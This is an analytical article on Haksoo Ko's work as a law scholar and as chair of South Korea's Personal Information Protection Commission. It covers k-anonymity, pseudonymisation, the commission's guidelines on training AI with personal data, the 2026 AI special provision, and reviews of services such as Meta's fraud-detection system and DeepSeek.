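# Haksoo Ko on AI, personal data and regulation

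## Haksoo Ko's career and his case for standards over fixed rules

Haksoo Ko (고학수, also spelled Ko Hak-soo or Koh Haksoo) is a professor of law at Seoul National University who works on data privacy, artificial intelligence and the economic analysis of law. From October 2022 to October 2025 he chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection regulator. He took office nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so during his term the commission had to work out how a 2011 privacy statute applied to models trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it about real people. Ko had already argued in print that regulators should set a general duty and fit it to the circumstances, and he had criticised the Korean government for relying on a single statistical test.

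### From law and economics to the commission

Ko trained as an economist and a lawyer. SisaIN's *고학수*, a profile from a Korean news organisation, lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in economics from Seoul National University, then a law degree and an economics doctorate from Columbia University. He practised at the Wall Street firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed and at Sejong in Seoul, and taught at Yonsei University before joining the Seoul National University law faculty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Haksoo Ko*, a profile by a privacy think tank where he is now a senior fellow, also lists his presidencies of the Korean and Asian law and economics associations and of the Korean Association for AI and Law. Most of Ko's writing on data starts from law and economics, which treats legal rules as incentives and examines their costs and who bears them.

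At the university, Ko co-directed the AI Policy Initiative (SAPI). It has brought Korean and foreign academics and practitioners together on AI policy since 2017, according to *Seoul AI Policy Conference 2025* (2025), the Center for Trustworthy AI's notice for a conference it runs with SAPI. Much of SAPI's applied work has been with NAVER, the Korean internet company. Futurium's *AI for people*, a case study on a European Commission website, dates that collaboration to 2018 and credits it with NAVER's AI Ethics Principles of February 2021 and a November 2022 consultation process for applying them to new services. ETNews reported that the five principles cover AI for people, diversity, reasonable explanation combined with convenience, safety in design, and privacy and security. NAVER (2022) and SAPI then published a joint report on how the company uses AI, and NAVER (2023) followed it with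 case studies of the principles in practice. After a presentation in Geneva, NAVER reported that SAPI has also written annual reports with the Universal Rights Group since 2022 on a human-rights approach to new technology. Ko was already at the commission when the NAVER reports came out, so they are better evidence of SAPI's work than of his own views.

President Yoon Suk-yeol appointed Ko on 6 October 2022. Lee reports in *President Yoon Appoints Seoul National University Professor Ko Hak-su* that the post carries ministerial rank but needs no confirmation hearing, and that it had been vacant since the previous month, when Yoon Jong-in resigned with about a year of his term left. The presidential office made Ko responsible for both thorough protection of personal information and a safe and reliable system for using data. Ko had ordinary academic ties to industry, including a Google Faculty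 Research Award and SAPI's work with NAVER, and the law he was now to enforce applies to both companies.

Ko served his full three-year term. In his *Initial Principal Investigator's Message*, he recalls leaving the university's Center for Trustworthy AI soon after its research began in 2022 and returning in October 2025, ready to rejoin it. The International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a Seoul conference in November 2026 list him as an emeritus fellow of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, a full fellow of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, and an adviser to the Korea Chief Privacy Officers Council. He sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024. In 2026, he set out the lessons of his three-year term in an essay on privacy and innovation.

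### What the Personal Information Protection Act requires

The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) dates from 2011 and covers both public bodies and private businesses. It applies to information about living people that could identify them. Ko, Leitner and colleagues (2016), in *Structure and Enforcement of Data Privacy Law in South Korea*, traced the basic principles in its Article 3 to the OECD's privacy guidelines. Two of those principles matter most for AI. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to say why it is collecting data and keep to that purpose. Minimisation allows it to collect only the data it needs for that purpose.

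An organisation also needs a lawful basis, which under PIPA is usually consent, given after the organisation tells people what it wants to do. Consent is not needed where another law requires the processing, a public body needs the data for its official work, a contract with the person depends on the processing, or the processing clearly serves the person's own interests. There is also an exception for legitimate interests, which applies when the organisation's justified interest outweighs the person's rights. In 2016, Ko and his co-authors thought these exceptions had very limited reach. Organisations had hardly used some of them, and it was unclear what "legitimate interests" meant or who could decide that they applied.

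Using sensitive data, such as health records or political views, requires separate consent unless another law permits it. In principle, transferring personal data abroad also requires separate consent. After consenting, people can still ask to see their data, have errors corrected and demand that the processing stop.

Ko and colleagues called the Korean data protection regime arguably one of the strictest in the world, and attributed the near absence of data brokers in the country mainly to its reliance on consent. They also noted that once a person had consented to a transfer abroad, the data could leave without limit and the regulator had, in principle, no room to intervene. In the European Union, by contrast, regulators judge whether the receiving country protects data adequately. A strict formal requirement can thus protect people less than a looser one that requires judgement.

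In 2016, the PIPC had no enforcement authority. Several other agencies policed data protection under several statutes, with the Korea Communications Commission in charge of most online activity. A Japanese-language study of the 2020 reform, 金 (2022), *韓国における 2020 年データ三法をめぐる評価と課題*, lists an independent supervisory authority and less overlap between regulations among the main changes. The new commission opened in August 2020 and can investigate organisations, recommend or order changes to their practices, and fine them. It makes these decisions collectively, so a ruling from Ko's years does not necessarily reflect Ko's own opinion.

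### Rules, standards and k-anonymity

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what people must do, such as drive no faster than 60 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, states the aim and leaves its application to the facts. Ko and a co-author, Lee, used this distinction in *Rule or Standard* (2017) to criticise how South Korea had tried to open up its data.

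Their target was a set of guidelines that several Korean agencies had issued on 30 June 2016. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the agencies took the position that de-identified data was no longer "personal information", so companies could analyse it without consent. To de-identify data, a company reviewed it, altered it, had the result assessed, and then monitored it for signs that people could be re-identified. The assessors, according to another Mondaq briefing, were a panel of at least three experts, most of them from outside the company. They were to give k-anonymity priority over other privacy tests.

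A table is k-anonymous if at least k records share each combination of values in the columns an outsider might already know about a person, such as age and district. The usual way to raise k is to blur the values. For example, Kim's (2017) slides on the guidelines, made for a United Nations trade conference, turn an age of 35 into "30s". The invented clinic file below does the same for six patients.

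| Original record | Released record |
|---|---|
| 31, Mapo, asthma | 30s, Mapo, asthma |
| 34, Mapo, diabetes | 30s, Mapo, diabetes |
| 37, Mapo, migraine | 30s, Mapo, migraine |
| 42, Jongno, diabetes | 40s, Jongno, diabetes |
| 45, Jongno, diabetes | 40s, Jongno, diabetes |
| 48, Jongno, diabetes | 40s, Jongno, diabetes |

In the original file, every combination of age and district is unique, so k is 1. Someone who knows that a 34-year-old neighbour from Mapo visited the clinic can find the neighbour's diagnosis. In the released file, each combination covers three people, so k is 3, and the neighbour's record could be any of the three.

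The grouping does not protect the 45-year-old from Jongno, though. All three records in that group show diabetes, so an acquaintance can learn the diagnosis with certainty even though the table passes the test at k = 3. If the threshold were 5, the clinic would have to merge the groups into something like "30s to 40s, Seoul", which gives k = 6 but removes the age and district detail that a researcher probably wanted. The value of k is also the same whether the clinic posts the file on the internet or shows it to two researchers in a locked room who have signed a contract not to identify anyone.

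Ko and Lee compared k-anonymity to setting one speed limit for every road, regardless of traffic, time of day or number of lanes. They argued for a risk-based approach, which they said has to rest on a standard. Under a standard, the question for the clinic would be how likely it is that this recipient, with these safeguards, could identify the patients. The same file might then be acceptable in the locked room but not on the internet. The analogy is a little unfair to the guidelines, since the expert panel also judged how well the company managed its data, although a panel with a numerical threshold will tend to rely on it.

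*Rule or Standard* concedes that a rule is simpler and easier to follow than a standard. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, but may only learn what counted as reasonable driving when a court decides the case. A rule lets the regulator do the hard thinking once, in advance, while a standard leaves every company to do it again for each project, and a small firm without a privacy lawyer may do it badly or give up. This could work against Ko and Lee's own aims. They were worried that Korea had plenty of data but hesitated to use it, apparently because its privacy law was so strict, and a vaguer test could make a cautious company even more hesitant. Whether a standard works better than a rule therefore depends a good deal on how much the regulator explains it beforehand, and under Ko the PIPC would put much of its effort into principle-based guidance.

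### The 2020 reform and pseudonymised data

The National Assembly amended the main data statutes in January 2020, effective that August. In *How to de-identify personal data in South Korea*, Ko and Park (2020) highlight the introduction of pseudonymised data. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *PseudonymizationㆍCombination of Pseudonymized Information* defines this as data from which nobody can identify a particular individual without additional information that would restore the original. For example, a clinic might replace each patient's name with a code and lock the list of codes away. Each patient's records stay distinct, so a researcher can follow one patient over several years, which is hard to do once the clinic has combined patients' data into groups.

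Under Article 28-2 of PIPA, an organisation may process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. If it passes the data on, it must leave out anything that could single out an individual. The 2016 guidelines had tried to move data outside privacy law altogether, but the reform removed the need for consent while keeping pseudonymised data inside the law, under conditions.

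Ko and Park thought the amendments arguably owed much to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but they pointed to one unusual Korean feature, which is that designated agencies must combine pseudonymised datasets from different organisations. Caution is understandable, because a hospital's file and a card company's file may each be harmless alone but identify a person when combined. The requirement is the same however sensitive the datasets are, which makes it a rule in Ko and Lee's sense. Asia Economy's *Dataset Integration Should Allow Flexible Approaches in Practice*, an opinion article from July 2020, made this criticism and contrasted the GDPR's risk-based approach with a Korean law that had stayed rule-based. The reform therefore went only part of the way that Ko had urged in 2017. It left room for judgement about what counts as "scientific research",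 but little in its fixed list of purposes or its requirement to use a designated agency.

Other critics thought the reform had gone too far. Takagi and Hyun (2024), in *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation*, describe challenges by several civic groups, who argued that it violated a constitutional right to decide what happens to one's own personal information. Better pseudonymisation would not meet this objection, because a person may object to a company using her medical history even if nobody there could ever find out that it is hers. Pseudonymisation has nonetheless become more important since. IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* describes it as a legal gateway to using data without consent, shaped partly by regulatory guidance and a Supreme Court decision.

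### Prediction, opacity and human autonomy

Ko was interested in how people use data as well as in data law. Park and Ko (2020), in *Machine Learning and Law and Economics*, explain machine learning to scholars trained in regression. Econometricians mostly want to infer how one variable relates to another in data they already have, while courts and regulators often need to make predictions about cases they have not seen. A model that fits the old data very closely can predict new cases badly because it captures random variation in the sample along with the pattern.

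Park and Ko illustrate the problem with an imaginary bankruptcy court that wants to predict whether companies in reorganisation will survive or face liquidation. The court has the debt-to-equity ratio and net profit margin of each company in 40 past cases, two of which are outliers from the 1997 Asian financial crisis. Park and Ko fit three models on 28 cases and test them on the other 12. The first is a logit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which uses the coefficients θ that make the observed outcomes most likely. The other two add a penalty for large coefficients, so that a few unusual cases have less influence on the model. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the absolute values, C(|θ₀| + |θ₁| + |θ₂|), and ridge regression the sum of the squares, C(θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂²). Park and Ko choose the strength of the penalty, C, by repeatedly holding out a quarter of the 28 cases and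 checking the errors on them.

The plain logit gets 7 of the 12 test cases right (58%), lasso 8 (67%) and ridge 10 (83%). The example shows why one should judge a predictive model on cases that were not used to fit it. The results are not evidence about real bankruptcies, because the data are invented and a single case changes the accuracy rate by more than eight percentage points. Park and Ko also warn that lasso and ridge penalties do not always improve accuracy.

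The evidence they cite on courts is mixed. A study of bail decisions in New York City estimated that replacing judges' predictions with a model's could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. But in one experiment, COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, did no better than a simple formula with two features, although it collects 137.

Park and Ko also apply the distinction between rules and standards to the question of whether a machine could replace a judge. Much of the law that judges apply consists of standards, and automating the job would often require turning those standards into rules. That can make decisions worse when the data are hard to measure or omit something important. They report growing support for the more modest option of presenting a model's output to the judge as an expert opinion, much as regression analysis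 is already presented in antitrust trials.

Park and Ko also worry about opacity. Deep learning models learn their own intermediate features, and people often cannot tell what those features represent. If such a system decides whether someone gets a loan, Park and Ko see a threat to human autonomy, since the applicant can neither understand nor contest the decision. They see a drawback to the obvious remedy, disclosure. If a lender published its full scoring formula, applicants could adjust whatever the formula rewards without becoming any more likely to repay, and the score would become less predictive. The people harmed might include the young borrowers with thin credit files whom the model was meant to help.

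This argument is strongest against publishing the whole formula. It is much weaker against telling one applicant why the lender turned her down, because that reveals far less. Park and Ko call for research to find the optimal point between a well-functioning model and human autonomy. This framing is natural for two law-and-economics scholars, but it assumes that autonomy can be traded against accuracy at some rate, and they do not say how to measure it.

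## How AI developers may use personal data

A company that trains a language model collects billions of words from the web, and many of them are about real people, including writers' names, reviews of named dentists and phone numbers in old classified advertisements. PIPA's usual basis for using such data is consent, but the company cannot realistically ask for it, because it mostly does not know who wrote the posts, cannot reach the writers, and would also need consent from everyone the posts mention. It therefore has to find another ground in the statute, and developers have struggled to tell which one applies. They name the lack of a clear lawful basis other than consent as their greatest difficulty, according to *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the government-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute.

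### Ko's case for principles

In a July 2024 talk to the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea (AmCham), Ko said that PIPA came from the analogue era and "was not designed with the AI-era in mind", as quoted by Cho in *Amcham hosts discussion on privacy policies in AI era*. He said technology was changing so much that the commission had no choice but to move from rules to principles. PIPA dates from 2011, well into the digital era, but it does assume that an organisation can identify the people whose data it collects and tell them why it is collecting it, which a company training on web text usually cannot do.

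Under principle-based regulation, PIPA's general duties stay as they are, and the regulator explains how they apply to activities such as model training. In his 2026 essay *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies*, Ko recalls that the commission thought this approach inevitable because nobody could predict how AI would develop, and detailed rules would therefore be too rigid and would stifle a young field. In 2017 he had objected that one rule could not suit every dataset, but in the essay he worries mainly that a rule will not keep up with the technology.

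Ko accepts that principles are vague. He thinks uncertainty about what is lawful often holds innovation back more than privacy protection does, so the commission had to publish enough guidance to show how it read the law. He also denies that the result was "light-touch privacy". There is some tension in this approach, because the commission also imposes the fines, so cautious companies will tend to treat its detailed guidance as a rule, whatever the commission calls it.

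When the commission announced its first AI policy in August 2023, Ko said that practical efforts to minimise privacy infringements mattered more than unconditional "zero risk", as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Eliminating Personal Data Infringement While Preserving the AI Ecosystem*. In his essay, he argues that under this approach companies need to reassess risks periodically, because risks change as the technology does. He adds that any one safeguard may have an unknown hole, so companies should use several independent ones, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, and judge the risk of the whole system.

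This seems right, since the only sure way to stop a model from revealing personal data is to train it on none. But it leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. A company gets most of the benefit of training on a forum's posts, while the people who wrote them bear most of the risk, so the company will probably accept more risk than they would.

### The August 2023 policy direction

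The commission had no separate standards for AI when it announced its policy on 3 August 2023. It arranged its past interpretations and decisions, along with the relevant precedents, by the stage of an AI project.

At the planning stage, developers should follow privacy by design, which means building protection in from the start. For collection, the policy set out separate principles for general personal data, publicly available data, video data and biometric data. The commission recognised that large language models may need some publicly available data and described the conditions for using it. Its plans for privacy-enhancing technologies apply mainly to training. It promised more research, guidelines, and secure zones where companies unsure whether a technique was good enough could test it. The policy was least complete on the service stage, where the commission put off guidance on what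 companies must disclose and how people could exercise their rights until it had studied the matter further.

Asia Business Daily reported how the commission planned to settle the remaining details. A new AI Privacy Team would answer companies' questions case by case, and a council of companies, developers, academics, lawyers and civic groups would help write detailed standards. The commission also promised a prior adequacy review, in which it and a business would agree on safeguards before launch, and a model for assessing risk, so that it could regulate more dangerous systems more strictly.

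### Training on public web posts

The detailed standard for web data came on 17 July 2024, the day before Ko's AmCham talk. *South Korea unveils guidelines on AI developers' use of publicly available personal data* (Yoo, 2024) reports that the commission wanted to resolve uncertainty where the law had no clear rules. The commission worked with the promised council, which had 30 experts and a co-chair from LG AI Research, itself an AI developer.

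The guideline brought training on public data under Article 15(1)6 of PIPA, the exception for legitimate interests. Ko and his co-authors had called the meaning of this exception unclear in 2016. According to KLRI's summary, the developer's interests must clearly prevail, and the developer must put safeguards in place and give people ways to exercise their rights. PPC Land, a marketing trade site that misdates the guideline to August 2025, describes a three-part test of legitimate purpose, necessity and a weighing of interests.

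A hypothetical company in Seoul wants to train a Korean chatbot on public forum and blog posts. In one post, a woman used her real name to ask for advice about a debt and left her phone number.

The company first has to say what the model is for, such as generating and translating text, and then show that it needs the data for that purpose. In the guideline's example, a developer of medical diagnosis AI should leave out people's income and property. A chatbot company will find it harder to decide what to leave out, because almost any text helps a model learn Korean. It clearly does not need the woman's phone number, but it is much less clear whether it needs her story about the debt. For a general-purpose model, I expect this part of the test to exclude little beyond identifiers.

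The third part, in which the company weighs its interest against those of the people in the data, therefore matters most. The result depends a good deal on safeguards. The company can check where its data comes from, delete or mask names and numbers before training, store the data securely, and filter both what users type and what the model produces. It should also set criteria for collecting training data and put them in its privacy policy. The guideline recommends a privacy impact assessment and a "red team", whose members attack the model to see what data they can extract. If the company does most of this, a stranger is unlikely to extract the woman's number, and the company can fairly argue that its interest clearly outweighs hers. It has almost no basis for that argument if it scrapes everything and filters nothing.

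The company does not have to adopt every safeguard. It can choose a combination, taking into account that some safeguards make a model less accurate or more biased and that others are still immature. Ko wanted principles to allow this flexibility, but it leaves the company to weigh the options itself when it has a stake in the result. The commission may see that reasoning only if it investigates or the company asks for a review.

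The woman also has the right to ask the company to delete her data or stop using it, and the company must disclose in its privacy policy that it collects public data, along with the main sources. The company can easily delete her post from the dataset so that the next model does not learn from it, but the current model already has. For that model, the company can block her name and number in the output or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. A more basic obstacle is that she will probably never know she can ask, because she has never dealt with the company and has no reason to read its privacy policy.

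### Risk management and the August 2025 guideline

In December 2024, the commission published its AI privacy risk management model. Ko describes risk assessment frameworks that companies can turn into repeatable workflows as one of the commission's main tools. Repeating the legitimate-interests test matters because a system can change after the first assessment. If the chatbot company later lets its model search the web or remember earlier conversations, the original assessment no longer describes the system. A filter that was good enough for the old version may miss personal data that reaches the new version by another route.

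The commission issued a broader guideline on generative AI on 6 August 2025, two months before Ko's term ended. It covers four phases: setting an objective, choosing a strategy, training, and running the finished system. It also addresses what a company may do with its own users' data, which the 2024 guideline had mostly left aside. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, sets out the legal bases, which would apply to the chatbot company as follows.

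| Data the company wants to train on | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Public web posts | Legitimate interests, under Article 15(1)6 |
| Users' chats, within the purpose for which it collected them | The existing basis, such as consent, contract or legitimate interests |
| Users' chats, for a new but related purpose | "Additional use" under Article 15(3), if the company can show the connection |
| Users' chats, for an unrelated purpose | Pseudonymisation or anonymisation, or a separate ground under Article 18(2) |

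Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Companies should decide whether to do it at the strategy stage, when they also choose between a commercial AI service, a publicly available model and one of their own. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model on its customers' messages is training on personal data, even if it has never scraped the web, and needs a basis from the lower rows of the table. Companies can also use fine-tuning as a safeguard, to make a model less likely to disclose personal data.

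The other safeguards are more specific than before. Developers should skip content marked "no scraping". This helps the woman on the forum only if the site's operator marks it. They should remove, pseudonymise or anonymise sensitive data before training, and protect the model against attempts to reconstruct its training data. Systems that look up documents in an outside database while answering need extra protection. After launch, the company must give people a way to report harmful output. Its chief privacy officer oversees the whole process.

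### Where guidance ran out

Suppose the chatbot company also runs a telephone helpline and has years of recorded calls. It told callers that it was recording them to handle their enquiries, but it now wants to use the recordings to train a model that recognises when a caller is the target of a fraud. This purpose may be too remote from the original one to count as additional use, and the company would struggle to get new consent from past callers. Pseudonymisation might spoil the recordings because it can damage the features of speech that a model needs to learn, as 장 (2026) explains in ZDNet Korea's *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행*.

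The commission could explain the limits on reuse in a guideline, but only the National Assembly could change them. Rather oddly, a company could train on a stranger's forum post without asking her, but could not do the same with its own customers' calls. Purpose limitation explains the difference, since the company had promised only its customers that it would use their data for a particular purpose, but the customers were not obviously at greater risk.

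Self-driving cars raise the same problem. 방 (2026), in *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용*, points out that a driving model has to learn from people's posture, small movements and position on the road as well as recognise faces and number plates. Ko's reason for using the original video is that masking everyone in it would be extremely cumbersome. This is a weaker reason, because better software may make masking easier, but developers would still need the original video if masking removes information the model needs.

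The commission had let some developers use original recordings in regulatory sandboxes, but these exemptions last two years by default and four at most. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) adds that exemptions under separate industry-promotion laws did not protect privacy well enough. The commission wanted a permanent basis in the general privacy law, under its own supervision.

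### The AI special provision

In November 2024, the commission announced that it would seek to amend PIPA so that developers of socially essential AI could use personal data more flexibly, subject to safety measures, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission "Flexible Use of Personal Data"*. Ko repeated the plan in an address on 3 January 2025, promising to make it possible to use personal data for socially necessary AI and to promote changes to the law, according to the newspaper's *New Year's Address*.

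According to Shin & Kim, Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party introduced the first of the two bills on 31 January 2025, and Koh Dong-jin of the rival People Power Party introduced the second on 13 March. Ko left the commission that October, before the National Assembly's policy committee approved a merged version on 14 May 2026. The Assembly passed it on 20 August, when Song Kyung-hee was chairing the commission. The government promulgated it on 8 September, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to 장. Ko helped put the change on the commission's agenda, but the legislators produced the text, and Song is responsible for implementing it.

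BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, goes through the new Articles 28-12 to 28-15. A developer has to meet three requirements:

1. The technology must be difficult to develop with anonymised or pseudonymised data.
2. The developer must process the data in a secure environment, or add safeguards suited to the circumstances, for example if it works in the cloud.
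3. The purpose must include the public interest, a benefit to society, or the protection of the people concerned or of others. The risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests must also be manifestly low.

A developer has to meet all three requirements, although the commission's unofficial English press release joins the first and third with "or". It then needs the commission's approval. 방 reports that the commission will decide within 30 days for a new kind of case and within 15 for one that resembles an earlier case. The commission can attach conditions, and it decides case by case which parts of PIPA to set aside, which can include the restrictions on reuse and on sensitive data, and the duty to notify people.

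For sensitive data and other high-risk uses, the developer must assess the risks before the commission decides. The developer must also describe the use in its privacy policy. The commission must publish the applicant's name and a summary of any risk assessment, and check compliance periodically. It must halt the processing if the developer lied to get approval, breaks a condition, or fails to start within six months without good reason.

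The helpline company might well qualify, since it recorded the calls lawfully and preventing fraud benefits society. The provision would not cover the forum posts. BKL reads the provision as applying only to the reuse of data, so a company would need another basis for collecting new data or giving data to others.

Many details are still open. The commission published a draft enforcement decree on 23 November 2026 and is taking comments until 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고*). The draft would require developers to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*).

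### The dispute over consent and discretion

Civic groups were still fighting the bill a week before the vote, when Jenny Lee's *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* (2026) reported their last attempt to stop companies from training on raw, identifiable data without consent. KLRI had set out the objection more fully in December 2025. It said the bills might restrict people's control over their own information too much. It also said that PIPA already let developers use pseudonymised data, so a broad second route for original data might make the rest of the system ineffective.

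In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview in a Korean health-equity journal, Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights says people should have a right to know when a company trains AI on their data, and a right to opt out. She was discussing AI law in general, but the special provision does poorly by her standard. If the commission sets aside the duty to notify people, they would have to find out from a privacy policy or the commission's website. The provisions it can set aside do not seem to include people's existing rights to see their data and have the processing stopped, but those rights are of little use to someone who learns of the training after it has finished.

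KLRI replies that personal data is partly a community asset and that a system centred on prior consent is too rigid for AI, although it also insists on detailed safeguards. This will not persuade anyone who values consent because it gives people control over their own information. The commission's practical argument is stronger. Some developers were already using original recordings in sandboxes, and the new provision puts such use under the privacy regulator, with published decisions and regular checks.

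Others object to the commission's power to decide. Kyoungsic Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, argues that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies working within enforceable limits to the regulator, and asks who will supervise the regulator. Shin & Kim call it, in effect, a permit system. This departs from the 2024 guideline, under which the company applies a general test itself. A permit gives developers the certainty that Ko thought they lacked, and it replaces a company's private judgement with a public one. But terms such as "social benefit" are broad, and Song presented the provision as a way to widen the use of personal data at a time when AI determines national competitiveness. A commission with that aim may be inclined to approve applications.

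KLRI, however, thought most companies would find it very hard to show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough, and it reported concerns that the public-benefit requirement would make the provision much less useful. It suggested that a profit-making project should be able to qualify if it also benefits society. If the commission reads the requirements strictly, few companies will qualify, but reading them loosely enough to let more in would create the general exception that critics fear. KLRI also warned that the commission would need more specialist reviewers and a separate organisation for follow-up checks. Without them, it will have trouble testing a developer's claims about an unfamiliar system in 30 days.

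## Reviewing AI services before launch and investigating them afterwards

While Ko chaired the commission, people kept asking him whether he was a genuine data protectionist or a supporter of unhindered data use. In his 2026 essay, he rejects the choice because he thinks the usual obstacle to innovation is legal uncertainty. "Privacy law does not inherently block innovation; poorly engineered compliance pathways do," he writes. A company may launch an AI service before the regulator has worked out how the law applies, and then face an investigation. A cautious company that foresees this may not launch.

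This explains some cases better than others. PIPA's limits on reuse held back the imaginary helpline company, and better advice could not have changed them. The commission under Ko could tell a company what the law already allowed and, where the law itself was the obstacle, relax particular requirements under supervision.

### Prior adequacy review

The commission began piloting its prior adequacy review on 13 October 2023, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC to commence AI oversight* (2023). The procedure has four steps:

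1. A business applies voluntarily before launch. It describes how the service will use personal data and proposes safeguards.
2. The business and the commission work on the safeguards together. The options are much the same as for training on public web posts, along with strict limits on who can see the data.
3. The commission decides whether the safeguards are adequate for the risks. If they are, it confirms that the plan fits its reading of the law.
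4. After launch, the commission checks whether the business has done what it promised.

A business that carries out the plan properly is exempt from administrative sanctions, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Protection Commission Launches Dedicated AI Privacy Task Force*. A company that drops one of the agreed safeguards after launch can no longer count on the exemption.

Ko's main example is a Meta service that detects fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces without permission. Such software usually turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the celebrity's reference photo gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the face in one advertisement gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and the face in another gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.3).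 The distance from the reference is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14 for the first advertisement and √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.14 for the second. If the software flags distances below 0.5, it flags only the first advertisement.

The second face belongs to somebody else, perhaps an actor in an honest advertisement for shoes. Meta does not have the actor's consent, and it cannot tell that the face is irrelevant until the software has processed it. Ko writes that the commission resolved the concern about consent partly by considering what he calls the "temporary embedding" of images. If the software makes the embedding, compares it and discards it, Meta keeps nothing about the actor that it could later search or lose, which removes most of the risk. But the software still processes the face briefly, and Ko does not explain which provision of PIPA made that lawful.

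Toss, a Korean payment app, went through the same review for Face Pay, which lets shoppers pay with their faces. In Asia Economy's *A 'Prevention Bureau' Is Needed to Reduce New Technology Risks*, an interview from his last week in office, Ko said companies had dealt with privacy concerns about facial recognition by processing faces in real time without storing the images in a database. Toss can get consent more easily than Meta because it can ask each customer at registration, but storage is harder because a payment service has to keep something to compare the shopper's face with. Even if it keeps only an embedding, a customer whose embedding leaks cannot change their face. Face Pay had reached 200,000 shops by the time of the interview, so a mistake in the review would have affected many people.

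By September 2025, the commission had guided 15 services through the process, including an AI assistant from Kakao, the Korean internet company, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025). MLex reports that seven had launched and passed follow-up checks, but Asia Economy counts services still in testing among the seven. The companies told the commission that the process had reduced legal uncertainty, but this is fairly weak evidence because they had volunteered for the review and were answering their own regulator.

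The programme also covered just fifteen services in two years, and a review helps other companies only if they can find out what the commission decided. Many participants asked the commission to publish more anonymised precedents, which would make PIPA's standards more predictable, and it promised summaries by the end of the year. The commission said it still had to strengthen the programme's legal foundation.

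### Sandboxes, innovation zones and no-action letters

Ko's essay describes three other ways for a company or researcher to go ahead with an unusual use of data:

| Tool | What it permits | In return |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A time-limited experiment, such as developing self-driving cars or delivery robots with original, unblurred video | Strict control of access and records of where the data came from |
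| Personal Data Innovation Zone | Keeping data for up to five years, with possible renewal, and reusing it; checking pseudonymisation on a sample instead of the whole dataset | Work inside an environment more secure than usual |
| No-action letter | Going ahead with the commission's assurance that it will not take enforcement action | Keeping to the facts and conditions in the letter |

An innovation zone suits a hospital researcher who wants to reuse the same records for several studies, because she might otherwise have to destroy the data after one use. Ko says seven organisations have qualified to run such a zone, including Statistics Korea and the Korea National Cancer Center.

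The no-action letter, which the commission adapted from financial regulation, is much simpler than a prior adequacy review. Preparations began earlier, but the commission officially introduced it in November 2025, after Ko had left, and issued the first letter in December. It went to an international research project using pseudonymised health data from patients who had died. PIPA protects only living people, so much of the project may have fallen outside the statute. The letter fits Ko's thesis well, since without it researchers who were unsure of the law might have abandoned a lawful project.

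### OpenAI's fine and the language model review

The commission's early action against OpenAI was a conventional penalty. White & Case's *AI Legal News Summer Roundup* reports that in July 2023 it fined the company 3.6 million won, about $3,000, for failing to meet PIPA's notification requirements after a data breach. Asia Economy's *Big Tech Cannot Ignore Korea*, an account of Ko's year-end briefing, describes the fine as a penalty for the leak itself, which exposed credit card numbers and other data of about 600 Korean users. White & Case's explanation is more specific, and such a small fine fits a procedural failure better. Notification matters because people can't know to cancel a card unless they learn that its number has leaked. The case did not settle whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

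The commission used its new preliminary fact-finding review to examine that sort of question. According to the Korean law firm Hwawoo (2023), a March 2023 amendment added the review to PIPA as Article 63-2 so that the commission could act before harm occurred. Ko describes it as a quick way to learn how a new kind of service works. A company can explain its system without fear of an immediate formal investigation, and the commission can use what it learns to write better guidance.

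In early 2024, the commission reviewed how companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Naver handled data before and during the training of their language models and after release. The commission later said that reviewing the six services took about five months, according to Asia Economy's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). Ko says that the commission issued several minor corrective recommendations and that the companies gained a clearer idea of what the law required.

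Some of the problems were more serious for the people in the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes protection measures that providers were expected to follow from March 2024. They had to delete pages exposing phone numbers, bank details or resident registration numbers, which identify Koreans in official and commercial records. They also had to explain clearly how they used their customers' data in training.

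### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its chatbot app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. It had no representative in the country, so the commission emailed its questions to the company. On 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores. Asia Economy's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025) reports that the commission had recommended the withdrawal. But a commission official later called it voluntary, in Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

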